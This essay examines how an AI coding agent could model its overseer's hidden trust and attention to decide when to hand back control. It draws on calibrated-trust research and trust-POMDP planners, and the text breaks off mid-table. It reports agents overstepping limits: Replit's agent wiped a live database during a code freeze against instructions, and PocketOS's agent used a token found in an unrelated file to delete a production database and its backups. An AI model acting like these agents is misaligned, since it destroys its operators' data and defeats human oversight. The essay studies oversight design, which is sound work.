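# Modelling an Overseer's Trust as a Hidden State: Can Calibrated-Trust Research Tell an AI When to Hand Back Control?

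## The decision to hand back control, and how a planner handles what it cannot see

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents work under an *overseer*, a person who can approve, correct or stop what they do. The agent needs a rule for when to continue and when to *hand back control* by asking, escalating or stopping so that a human decides. The right moment depends partly on the task and partly on the overseer, who may be reading requests closely or approving them with little attention. This problem arose with self-driving cars and robots before coding agents. Roboticists have had the machine estimate the person's state of mind, while psychologists have studied when people's trust in automation is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do.

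Suppose a coding agent is tidying a company's customer records, and its next command would delete several thousand rows from the production database, the live copy the business runs on. The rows look like duplicates, but the agent has not confirmed that they are. Over the past hour, its overseer has approved forty routine requests to do things like list a directory, run the tests or install a package. A request to delete the rows would appear in the same box, with the same approval button.

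Similar cases occur in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic grants, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless. But users who approve by habit will also approve harmful commands, such as deleting rows from a production database, which rates a seven on the company's ten-point scale of harm. Agents have also done this kind of damage without asking anyone. Fortune (2025) reported that during a code freeze, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, encountered a credential mismatch.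 According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), it looked for a fix on its own instead of stopping to ask, and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database and its backups with a single call, and the outage lasted thirty hours, by the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

### Act, ask, escalate or stop

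The agent with the doubtful rows has four options. It can *act* by running the command. It can *ask*, pausing to check the command with its usual overseer. It can *escalate*, sending the decision to a slower and more careful review or to another person, perhaps the engineer who maintains the database. Or it can *stop*, leaving the rows where they are and the task unfinished. Asking takes a moment of the overseer's time, while escalating may take an afternoon. Stopping loses the benefit of the task and sometimes does further harm, since a half-finished change to a database can be worse than either the old version or the new one. The agent might also find a gentler command, such as one that moves the rows to an archive, but running that command is still acting, and the same four options apply to it.

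Anthropic's auto mode combines several of these. An automated classifier checks each command and blocks the risky ones, after which the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. These thresholds count blocked commands and don't measure whether the person who will now receive the prompts is reading them.

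That omission matters because asking is useful only if the answer is likely to depend on the facts. An overseer who approves everything will approve the deletion whether or not the rows are duplicates. Asking that overseer delays the deletion without changing the outcome, and it leaves a record of human approval that nobody should rely on.

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) quantifies this dependence. It models a robot that loses track of its position in a building and can ask people in nearby offices where it is. Each helper is described by availability (the chance of getting any answer), accuracy (the chance that an answer is right) and the penalty for interrupting them. In the test problem, the robot gains 10 points for reaching the right destination and loses 10 for reaching the wrong one, and after its first move it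 can be 75% sure where it is. If it continues without asking, it can expect 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. If it loses 1 point for asking someone who always answers and is always right, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9. If the helper always answers but is right only half the time, the answer doesn't help the robot choose between the two possible positions, so it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. The robot's question and its uncertainty are the same with both helpers, so whether it should ask depends on the helper's accuracy.

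Rosenthal and colleagues also assume that, unlike with a noisy sensor, asking the same person again yields no new observation. If that holds for the database overseer, repeating the prompt achieves nothing, and an agent that doubts the first answer should escalate.

When a helper is away from the office, the robot gets no reply and can infer the absence. The agent's problem is harder in one respect, because an inattentive overseer at an approval prompt still clicks "approve", and that click looks exactly like a considered one. The agent therefore also has to infer the overseer's *attention*, meaning whether they are examining what is put before them.

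### A model with a hidden part

Several kinds of mathematical model could represent an overseer. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) explain why they rejected two of the simpler ones. A hidden Markov model allows for unobservable mental states but leaves out the effect of the machine's actions on the person. A Markov decision process includes those actions but assumes that the machine can see every state. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, includes the machine's actions and also allows for states it cannot see.

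Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the definition that much of the later work on robots and people takes over. A POMDP has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways the situation might be | Overseer attentive or not; rows needed or not |
| Actions, A | What the agent can do | Act, ask, escalate, stop |
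| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ | The chance that an attentive overseer has drifted off after one more prompt |
| Reward, R(s, a) | The expected immediate gain or loss from taking a in s | A small gain for clearing duplicates, a large loss for deleting rows that someone needs |
| Observations, Ω | What the agent can perceive | Approval, rejection, no reply |
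| Observation probabilities, O(s′, a, o) | The chance of perceiving o when action a has led to s′ | The chance that an inattentive overseer rejects a request |
| Discount, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | How much the rest of the session counts against the next command |

The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If an overseer's tiredness after forty prompts affects the forty-first, the state must include tiredness. With the discount γ, the agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where each r is the reward at one step. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this equals the expected total reward when the work has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step.

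Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state it might be in. If it kept only its single best guess, it would act the same whether it was 51% or 99% sure that its overseer was paying attention, even though only the higher figure gives it much reason to rely on an approval. If the agent has computed its belief correctly, it does not need to remember the full history of approvals and rejections, because that history holds no further information about the present state. A planner looks for a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

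### Updating the belief

After each action the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If it held belief b, took action a and then observed o, its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The agent computes the sum first, multiplying the old probability b(s) of each state s by the chance of moving from s to s′ and adding the results. This gives the probability of s′ before the agent looks at the evidence. The agent then multiplies that probability by O(s′, a, o), which is how likely the observation would be if s′ were true. The divisor, Pr(o | a, b), is the overall chance of seeing o given the old belief and the action. It is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

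In a hypothetical example, the agent tracks only attention and starts with a 50% belief that the overseer is attentive. An attentive overseer rejects a harmless request 5% of the time, perhaps because the wording was unclear or a better command was available, and an inattentive overseer does so 1% of the time. Attention does not change between requests, so the sum in the formula returns the old belief. The agent asks to install a harmless package, and the overseer says no. The numerator is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for "attentive" and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for "inattentive". Dividing 0.025 by their total, 0.03, gives a new belief of about 83% that the overseer is attentive.

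One rejection of a harmless request raises the belief that the overseer is attentive from 50% to 83%, because attentive overseers reject such requests five times as often as inattentive ones. Attentive overseers approve 95% of harmless requests and inattentive ones 99%, so one approval only lowers the belief from 50% to 49%. Forty approvals in a row would lower it to about 16% if attention stayed fixed for the whole hour. It probably would not, and the transition probabilities account for this. If an overseer in either state has a 10% chance of switching between requests, the 83% falls to 77% before the next answer, because more overseers will have stopped paying attention than started again.

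These rates are invented, but at even odds they average to 3%, the rejection rate Anthropic reports for individual permission requests. Many other pairs have the same average, though. If attentive and inattentive overseers both rejected 3% of harmless requests, for example, a rejection would leave the belief at 50%. An agent using the wrong pair would do the same arithmetic and reach a confident but mistaken belief. Kaelbling and colleagues' method assumes a complete and correct model of the world. An engineer can come close to supplying one for a robot in a corridor, but for an overseer, somebody would have to measure how attentive and inattentive people actually respond.

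### Acting in order to learn

A POMDP treats asking a question as an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action can both change the world and yield information. Stopping to ask delays a robot, and driving forward may reveal a dead end by causing a crash. Deleting the rows would also give the agent information, because it would soon learn whether anyone had needed them. The planner compares all these actions by their expected reward, now and later, so information has value only when it improves later choices.

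In the standard example, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. At first the agent has no idea where the tiger is and would lose 45 points on average by opening a door, so it listens. After hearing the tiger once on the left, it is 85% sure, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 points on average. Hearing it on the left again raises that to 97%, and opening the right-hand door would now gain about 6.7 on average. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening were right only 65% of the time, the difference would have to be five. Less reliable evidence therefore requires more questions, which is awkward when the evidence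 is approval from a busy person.

The coding agent could ask its overseer a better question, such as which backup covers the table, which a person cannot answer by reflex. Suppose an attentive overseer answers correctly nine times in ten and an inattentive one once in ten. A right answer would raise the agent's belief that the overseer is attentive to 63%, from the 16% it held after forty approvals, and a wrong answer would lower it to 2%.

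In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that probes people in a comparable way. To find out whether a nearby driver is attentive, their simulated self-driving car edges into the driver's lane, brakes slightly in front, or inches into an intersection, and observes the reaction. Solving the full POMDP was infeasible, so they rewarded the car directly for reducing its uncertainty and for driving safely. Eight people tried it in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing identified both attentive and distracted drivers better than passive observation did. The sample was small, however, and the method assumes that a driver's attention stays fixed during probing. Sadigh and colleagues also warn that people may dislike being probed and that a defensive driver might turn aggressive.

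Probing can also be dangerous. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) includes driving scenarios in which the robot car starts out fast and close to a human driver. When the planner could explore freely, it changed lanes or crossed the intersection anyway to see whether the human would yield. A planner with limits on its exploration waited, and had significantly fewer near-misses. In the database case, submitting the real deletion to find out whether the overseer is paying attention is also a bad test, because an overseer who fails it will have approved the deletion.

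A safer design tests the person's attention separately from deciding whether to hand back control. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, by Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, studies a car that sometimes needs its driver to identify an object on the road. The car can also send "attention queries" about objects it has already recognised. In a web game with 39 players, those distracted by arithmetic problems answered a real query about 150 milliseconds (7%) faster when an attention query had come just before it, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. A planner that chose when to send attention queries raised correct answers from 92.8% to 98.2%, but only with a simulated driver generated by the same model the planner used. The queries also tend to increase the attention they are meant to test.

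Pant and colleagues include attention in the hidden state, Akash and colleagues include trust and workload, and *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) includes only trust. Each added variable needs its own transition and observation probabilities, estimated from data, so it is worth including only if its value would sometimes change the agent's action. The coding agent might reasonably run the command whoever was watching if the table had a tested backup, but without one the decision depends heavily on the person who would answer its prompt. The designer then has to decide which facts about that person should change the agent's choice.

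## Lee and See's account of calibrated trust

Trust is an obvious candidate for the model's hidden state because people tend to use machines they trust and reject machines they don't. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed what psychologists, sociologists and engineers knew about trust. They begin with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

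Lee and See describe these failures in terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, so that people miss its failures. *Disuse* is neglecting or rejecting automation that would help. Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering the people who must supervise the automation, and the operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

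Lee and See trace much disuse to false alarms, which can be frequent even with a good detector. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones. In a thousand commands it will raise about 51 alarms, only one of them genuine. An overseer who learns to ignore this detector is responding sensibly to its record, but will probably ignore the genuine alarm too.

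### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The agent can be a machine or another person. Without uncertainty or anything to lose, a person's decision hardly depends on trust. If the coding agent proposed to delete rows from a disposable copy of the customer records, the overseer's approval would reveal little about their trust in it.

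Earlier researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and as the state of being at risk. To reconcile these definitions, Lee and See borrow a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude here, while *reliance* is a behaviour. An operator's reliance often doesn't match their trust. They may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Understanding Is Key* describes operators of a simulated factory who used unreliable automation during faults because they could not manage by hand. An overseer facing a deadline may likewise approve a command from an agent they distrust, so a count of approvals measures reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust.

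People need trust because they cannot check everything. It matters less in a stable workplace with fixed procedures. Lee and See expect it to matter most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. Trust then replaces direct supervision and serves as a shortcut for deciding. For example, the overseer of a coding agent could query the customer table before answering every prompt, but would then be doing much of the agent's job. Lee and See stress, however, that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

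### The pasteurization plant experiments

Much of Lee and See's account of how trust changes comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s. Participants operated a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant, either by hand or with automatic controllers. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, participants in one of the experiments rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials, spread over three days.

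Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with the plant. In the first, the researchers introduced temporary and continuing faults, and each kind affected trust over several trials. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, add that a temporary fault lowered both trust and the plant's output for a while, but a continuing fault lowered only trust, because the operators learned to compensate with their own skill, though this took more work.

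Lee and See describe the gradual change in trust with a first-order differential equation. A fault has its largest effect immediately, and the rest of the effect follows over later trials along an exponential curve. As a simplified example, suppose an operator's trust and the controller's capability are measured on the same ten-point scale, and trust closes 30% of the gap between them after each trial. If capability drops from 9 to 5, trust falls from 9 to 7.8, then to 7.0, then to 6.4. The operator trusts the controller too much throughout, even though each adjustment is in the right direction.

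In the second experiment, operators' choices depended on how their trust in the controllers compared with their confidence in their own manual control, not on trust alone. Those with high self-confidence and low trust tended to work by hand, and those with low self-confidence tended to use the automation. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three controllers. The third experiment reproduced this under different faults, and operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

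Two overseers with the same opinion of a coding agent may therefore treat it differently. A database engineer could check the duplicates in a minute instead of relying on the agent, but a sales manager who cannot write a query has to rely on it. Self-confidence can also be misplaced. In a study that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that reproduced their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

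In the fourth experiment, Lee examined where operators looked for information and found that they monitored untrusted automation more often. Trust and attention are thus separate but related, and a planner that includes both in its hidden state should not treat them as independent.

### The loop from trust to evidence

Lee and See combine these results in a closed loop. Trust, workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of using the automation together shape a person's intention to rely on it. A lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system can prevent the person from acting on that intention. If they rely on the automation, they see some of what it does and revise their beliefs about it, which raises or lowers their trust.

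The loop can reinforce its own errors. People who distrust a system tend not to use it, so they have little chance to find out that it has improved. This is a particular problem with automation that carries out actions. A person can compare a display that highlights targets with the raw image without relying on the highlights, but an operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the pasteurization plant did not fully recover after the controllers became more reliable. People also monitor a highly trusted system less, so they miss some of its faults and may come to trust it even more. One operator can end up with fully manual control and another with fully automatic control, even if their starting points differed only slightly.

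Whether an overseer approves or rejects the deletion of customer records, they get poor evidence about it. An overseer who rejects it never finds out whether it would have been harmless. One who approves it without checking may learn of the damage only weeks later, when someone searches for a missing customer.

People are more likely to miss automation faults when they have other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who supervised highly reliable automation while doing other work often failed to detect its failures, whereas people in a separate study whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. The problem persisted with experienced pilots and when faults were rare. These misses may reflect excessive trust, but they don't prove it. Moray suggested that people with limited attention may be right to check a reliable system only occasionally, even though they will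 miss some failures.

People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily miss more of its failures. In one study in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. An agent that used a personality questionnaire to predict which overseers would miss its mistakes might rank them in the wrong order.

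The size of a fault also only weakly predicts how much it will lower trust. Trust tends to depend on a system's worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. Trust drops sharply when reliability falls below a certain level, which researchers have put at 90%, 70% and 60% in different systems. Lee and See conclude that there is no single threshold.

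### What people base their trust on

Lee and See adopt Lee and Moray's classification of three kinds of information that can support trust. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Forty commands without a mishap are evidence about the coding agent's performance. A report that it matched the rows on customer number as well as name would be evidence about process, and a notice from its maker that it is not meant for live databases would be evidence about purpose.

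Bonnie Muir, whose work from 1987 onwards helped to introduce the idea of calibrated trust in machines, expected trust to develop in stages. People would first find a machine predictable, then dependable, and only later have faith in it, as happens between romantic partners. In a 1996 experiment with a simulated plant, however, Muir and Moray found that faith came first. Lee and See explain the reversal by what people know at the start. Someone who has read a description of a machine's purpose can trust it on that basis before it has any track record. Later experiments with a similar simulated plant found that dependability mattered most throughout, so the order is still in dispute.

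Trust with several bases is more robust than trust with one. People also infer one kind of information from another, for example assuming that a system with a good record must use a sound method. That inference is risky for the database overseer, because none of the forty routine commands required the agent to recognise a duplicate customer.

Purpose is the least settled of the three when the agent is a machine. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, but Lee and See say that automation has no intentions and only embodies those of its designers. An agent that chooses its own actions can depart from what its designers wanted, as Replit's agent did during the code freeze. Knowing the designers' purpose therefore justifies less trust in such an agent than in an autopilot.

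### How information becomes trust

Lee and See describe three ways people form trust from this information. In *analytic* trust, a person reasons from evidence about likely gains and losses. *Analogical* trust comes from rules, reputation or membership of a familiar category. People trust an unknown engineer, for instance, because of the training and regulation behind the title. *Affective* trust is based on feeling, and Lee and See believe that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

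Several findings in the review are hard to explain if people form trust only by analysis. False alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. A research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. None of these details changed what the system could do. A planner that assumed the overseer updated trust statistically, using only the agent's successes and failures, would predict the wrong level of trust in all of these cases.

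### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use four properties to describe how well trust matches capability.

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The match between trust and what the system can do | The overseer expects almost no mistakes from an agent that makes many |
| Resolution | How finely trust distinguishes levels of capability | The agent's success rate ranges from 50% to 99% between tasks, but the overseer's expectations range only from 85% to 90% |
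| Functional specificity | How far trust attaches to a particular function or mode | The overseer trusts the agent to recognise duplicates because it installs packages well |
| Temporal specificity | How closely trust follows changes over time or between situations | A change to the customer numbers last night made the agent's matching unreliable, but the overseer trusts it as much as last week |

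On a graph of trust against capability, perfect calibration is a diagonal line. The region above the line is *overtrust*, which leads to misuse. Lee and See call the region below it *distrust*, which leads to disuse. Later researchers also call this *undertrust*.

A person can be exactly on the line on average and far from it where it counts. Suppose the coding agent proposes 100 commands in a week. Ninety are routine, and it gets 99% of those right. Ten are deletions, and it gets 69% of those right. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 69% = 96%. An overseer with no functional specificity expects 96% success from every command. If *t* is that uniform level of trust, *w* is a function's share of the commands and *c* is the agent's success rate at it, the average error in the overseer's trust is

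Σ w(t − c) = 0.9 × (96 − 99) + 0.1 × (96 − 69) = −2.7 + 2.7 = 0

By this measure the overseer is perfectly calibrated, even though they slightly undertrust the agent on routine work and overtrust it by 27 percentage points on deletions. They expect 0.4 mistakes in every ten deletions, but the agent makes 3.1 on average.

More routine work makes this worse. If the agent completes another 900 routine commands at the same success rate, its overall record rises to 98.7%. An overseer who tracks that figure accurately overtrusts the agent on deletions by almost 30 percentage points, although its success rate on deletions has not changed.

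Whether people hold a single level of trust seems to depend on the system. In the pasteurization experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently, which suggests high functional specificity. However, Wischnewski and colleagues describe one study in which a subsystem's failure lowered trust in the whole system, and another in which a single inaccurate system led people to distrust and double-check similar but independent ones. Lee and See say that specificity depends on the information operators receive and on their goals. The plant's operators could see separate controllers doing separate jobs, but a coding agent presents an installation and a deletion in the same box, so its overseer has less help in distinguishing the two.

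When temporal specificity is low, trust lags behind changes in capability. This lag acts like a delay in a control system, and Lee and See expect it to produce unstable swings in reliance. The operator whose trust was still at 6.4 three trials after capability fell to 5 would also be slow to regain trust, and would keep avoiding the controller after an engineer had repaired it.

### Advice for designers

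The review closes with recommendations, which Lee and See call tentative:

- Aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust.
- Show the automation's past performance, and how it varied with the situation.
- Reveal intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and simplify the algorithms where possible.
- Explain the automation's purpose and range of use in terms of the operator's goals.
- Train operators in its expected reliability, its mechanisms and the way situations affect it.
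- Take account of culture and workplace gossip, and be careful with humanlike features such as a synthetic voice.
- Judge trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration, especially where performance depends heavily on context.

Some of these can conflict with capability. A more complex algorithm may perform better but be harder to understand, so Lee and See accept that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes give better results when a person has to supervise it.

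The coding agent's makers could follow nearly all of this advice. They could show its record on deletions separately from its record on package installations, and have it list the rows it could not confirm as duplicates. But Lee and See write for people who design displays and training, and they give no rule that a machine could use to decide, during a task, when to hand back control.

Two passages in Lee and See come close to a rule for when a machine should hand back control. In a flight simulation they describe, adaptive automation returned engine monitoring to the participants for ten minutes. Afterwards, these participants detected substantially more automation failures than people whose monitoring task had stayed automated throughout. The result shows that handing work back can restore a person's vigilance, but Lee and See do not use it to work out when, or on what evidence, a machine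 should do so. They also recommend moving authority towards the machine by giving automation the final say over some time-critical decisions, because an operator may have no time to act.

Lee and See's view of the machine partly explains the gap. Two people are each aware of the other's behaviour and trust, and act accordingly. Lee and See point out that this symmetry is missing between people and machines. A planner that estimates its overseer's trust provides some of it, which raises a question that autopilot designers hardly faced in 2004.

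### From calibration to responsivity

Lee later revised the aim of this work in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), which argues that research on calibration pays too little attention to how people influence machines and to system-wide results such as cooperation and resilience. As automation becomes more capable, its operators become what Chiou and Lee call "co-operators". They write that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than try to maximize trust or even calibrate it. This process depends on the decision at hand, how each side interprets the other's signals, the order of their exchanges and the strategies they follow. The machine's *responsivity* and the pair's ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter most.

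Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations with particular goals. They propose five working criteria. A responsive machine has the resources for its task and reports in time when it lacks them. It anticipates what its human partner needs and detects when the partner has missed something relevant. It makes the division of work clear, keeps track of its surroundings, and puts shared goals ahead of the partner's own when they conflict.

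This is closer to a theory of handing back control than the 2004 advice was. An agent that met the criteria would report that it had not confirmed the duplicates, and would notice if its overseer missed that warning. The criterion about shared goals is more troubling. If the overseer wants the clean-up finished before lunch but the company needs the records, meeting this criterion would tend to mean sending the decision to someone else. Yet an agent could also cite the company's interests to justify overriding its overseer. Chiou and Jessica Lee do not say how an agent should tell these cases apart, or how much evidence that its overseer has missed a warning should make it stop.

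They also acknowledged that nobody yet had an instrument for measuring responsivity. *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems* (Lee, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) reports first attempts. In a survey, people rated machines as more responsive when the machines did a task that suited them. The researchers then designed an experiment in which 110 participants search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat, with help from a more or a less responsive language model. Pilot participants rated the more responsive version higher, although some appeared to copy and paste their answers. People can apparently tell the versions apart, but it is still unknown whether responsivity makes them better at supervising a machine.

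### Measuring the match

Calibration has proved hard to measure. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 experiments that tried to improve it. Researchers most often compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and took a higher rating for the better system as a sign of calibration. A higher rating shows only that people ranked the systems correctly. If two systems are right 60% and 90% of the time and people expect 80% and 95%, they rank the systems correctly but overtrust both.

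Some researchers correlated trust with capability instead, which Wischnewski and colleagues consider closer to the definition. But the correlation would be perfect even if people overestimated every system's capability by exactly 20 points.

In 18 of the papers, researchers worked out how much a person ought to rely on the system and compared that with how much participants actually did. Jensen and colleagues, for example, had participants look for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or delegate to an automated aid. Depending on the aid's reliability, delegating 18 images could count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This comparison shows whether people rely on the aid too much or too little, but they may delegate to save work rather than because they trust it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers generally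 distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a system's advice. Such measures don't preserve the distinction between attitude and behaviour on which Lee and See based their account.

Questionnaires avoid this confusion but have other limitations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still relies on a single overall rating of trust, which cannot reveal calibration without a separate measure of capability. A single rating also cannot show that someone trusts an agent too much with deletions and too little with installations. Many standard scales separate performance, process and purpose, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analysed these dimensions separately. Those who did found that the same intervention affected these dimensions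 differently. Reported trust may also not match behaviour, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measures participants' ability to find errors in a model's reasoning separately from their reported trust.

*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a system that tracks calibration while a person works. It subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. The system classifies the person as overtrusting if the difference is above a chosen threshold, and as undertrusting if it is equally far below zero. In either case, it displays a warning and changes the prompt to the language model. A lower threshold suits riskier work. With overall figures for the coding agent, however, the difference would be 96 − 96 = 0, so no warning would appear before the deletion. Both estimates must also be on the same scale, and it is not obvious what success rate corresponds to a trust rating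 of seven out of ten.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiments suggest that people usually notice which systems are more reliable. In some studies, however, they overtrusted the weak systems and undertrusted the strong ones, which is what poor resolution would produce. Drops in reliability also reduced trust more than equivalent improvements raised it. It is uncertain how far these findings hold for professional overseers, because Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers and only a few studies that recruited experts.

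Most of the interventions in the survey gave everyone the same information, whatever their current trust. Okamura and Yamada displayed a cue only when a participant seemed to be relying on the system too much or too little, and those participants did better than people who saw the system's performance continuously. Chen and colleagues, whose planner includes trust in its hidden state, had the robot change its own actions as well. To do that, the robot needed an estimate of trust that it could update from people's actions, without interrupting them with a questionnaire.

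## A planner that treats trust as a hidden variable

Chen and colleagues built their planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either stays put or *intervenes*, stopping the robot and moving the object by hand. In one study the arm could handle every object, but people new to the robot stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

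The planner chooses only the order of the objects. It cannot ask the person a question or offer them the glass, so the person takes control only on their own initiative. The coding agent in the database example has more options, but its model of the overseer would still need to infer trust from what the overseer does and predict how that trust will affect the overseer's next decision.

### One number in place of the history

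Someone deciding whether to stop the arm may draw on everything they have seen it do. In its most general form, the model therefore makes their choice depend on the objects left on the table, *x*, the robot's current action, *a*ᴿ, and the whole history of the interaction, *h*. That history grows with every step, and planning for every possible history quickly becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues replace it with a single number, θ, which stands for the person's trust:

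π(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, *h*) ≈ π(*a*ᴴ | *x*, *a*ᴿ, θ)

Here π is the probability that the person takes action *a*ᴴ. If the approximation holds, two people with different experiences of the robot but the same trust in it will behave alike when it reaches for the glass. The robot can see the table but not θ, so it keeps a belief over trust levels 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues call this model a *trust-POMDP*.

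Recent evidence suggests that trust does not capture everything important in the history. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) had 56 engineering students and researchers each inspect an AI system's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. But those odds also rose by 22% with each successive task, after adjustment for trust. Experience was changing people's choices in a way that their trust ratings did not capture, perhaps through fatigue, habit or growing familiarity. The study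 measured only what people intended to do, but it suggests that an overseer may respond differently to the fortieth request than to the first, even if their trust has not changed.

### How trust changes

The trust-POMDP sorts each step into one of nine outcomes: the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened, with a bottle, the can or the glass. Each outcome *e* has its own straight-line rule for turning the present level of trust into the next:

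θ′ = αₑθ + βₑ + noise

The model is called *linear-Gaussian* because its noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, whose spread also depends on the outcome. Chen and colleagues sample from the rule and normalise the results to get probabilities for the seven levels.

Suppose, using invented values, that a success has α = 0.8 and β = 1.4, and a failure has α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. A success would raise trust from 3 to 3.8, but only from 6 to 6.2. A failure would lower it from 6 to 4.5, but only from 3 to 2.4. The rules that Chen and colleagues fitted to people's answers show the same pattern, in which trusting people lose more trust after a failure and distrustful people gain more after a success.

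In this example, each failure lowers trust by 30% of its distance from the bottom of the scale. Lee and See's first-order equation has the same form, but its trust value moves towards the automation's capability. In the trust-POMDP, trust moves towards a level that depends on the latest outcome, and the robot's capability affects trust only by changing how often each outcome occurs.

### How trust affects intervention

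The second half of the model predicts whether the person will let the robot continue. It first converts trust into *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with object *j*:

*b* = S(γⱼθ + ηⱼ)

S is the sigmoid function, S(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each object has its own coefficients γ and η, so the same level of trust can mean more confidence with a bottle than with the glass. The model then weighs the rewards for success and failure, *r*ˢ and *r*ᶠ, to give the chance that the person stays put:

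P(stay put) = S(*b r*ˢ + (1 − *b*) *r*ᶠ)

An intervention has a reward of 0 for every object. Chen and colleagues chose the other rewards by hand and told participants what they were. The last three columns below show the equation's results for three levels of confidence in the robot.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of intervention if *b* = 50% | If *b* = 75% | If *b* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
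| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 38% | 32% | 28% |
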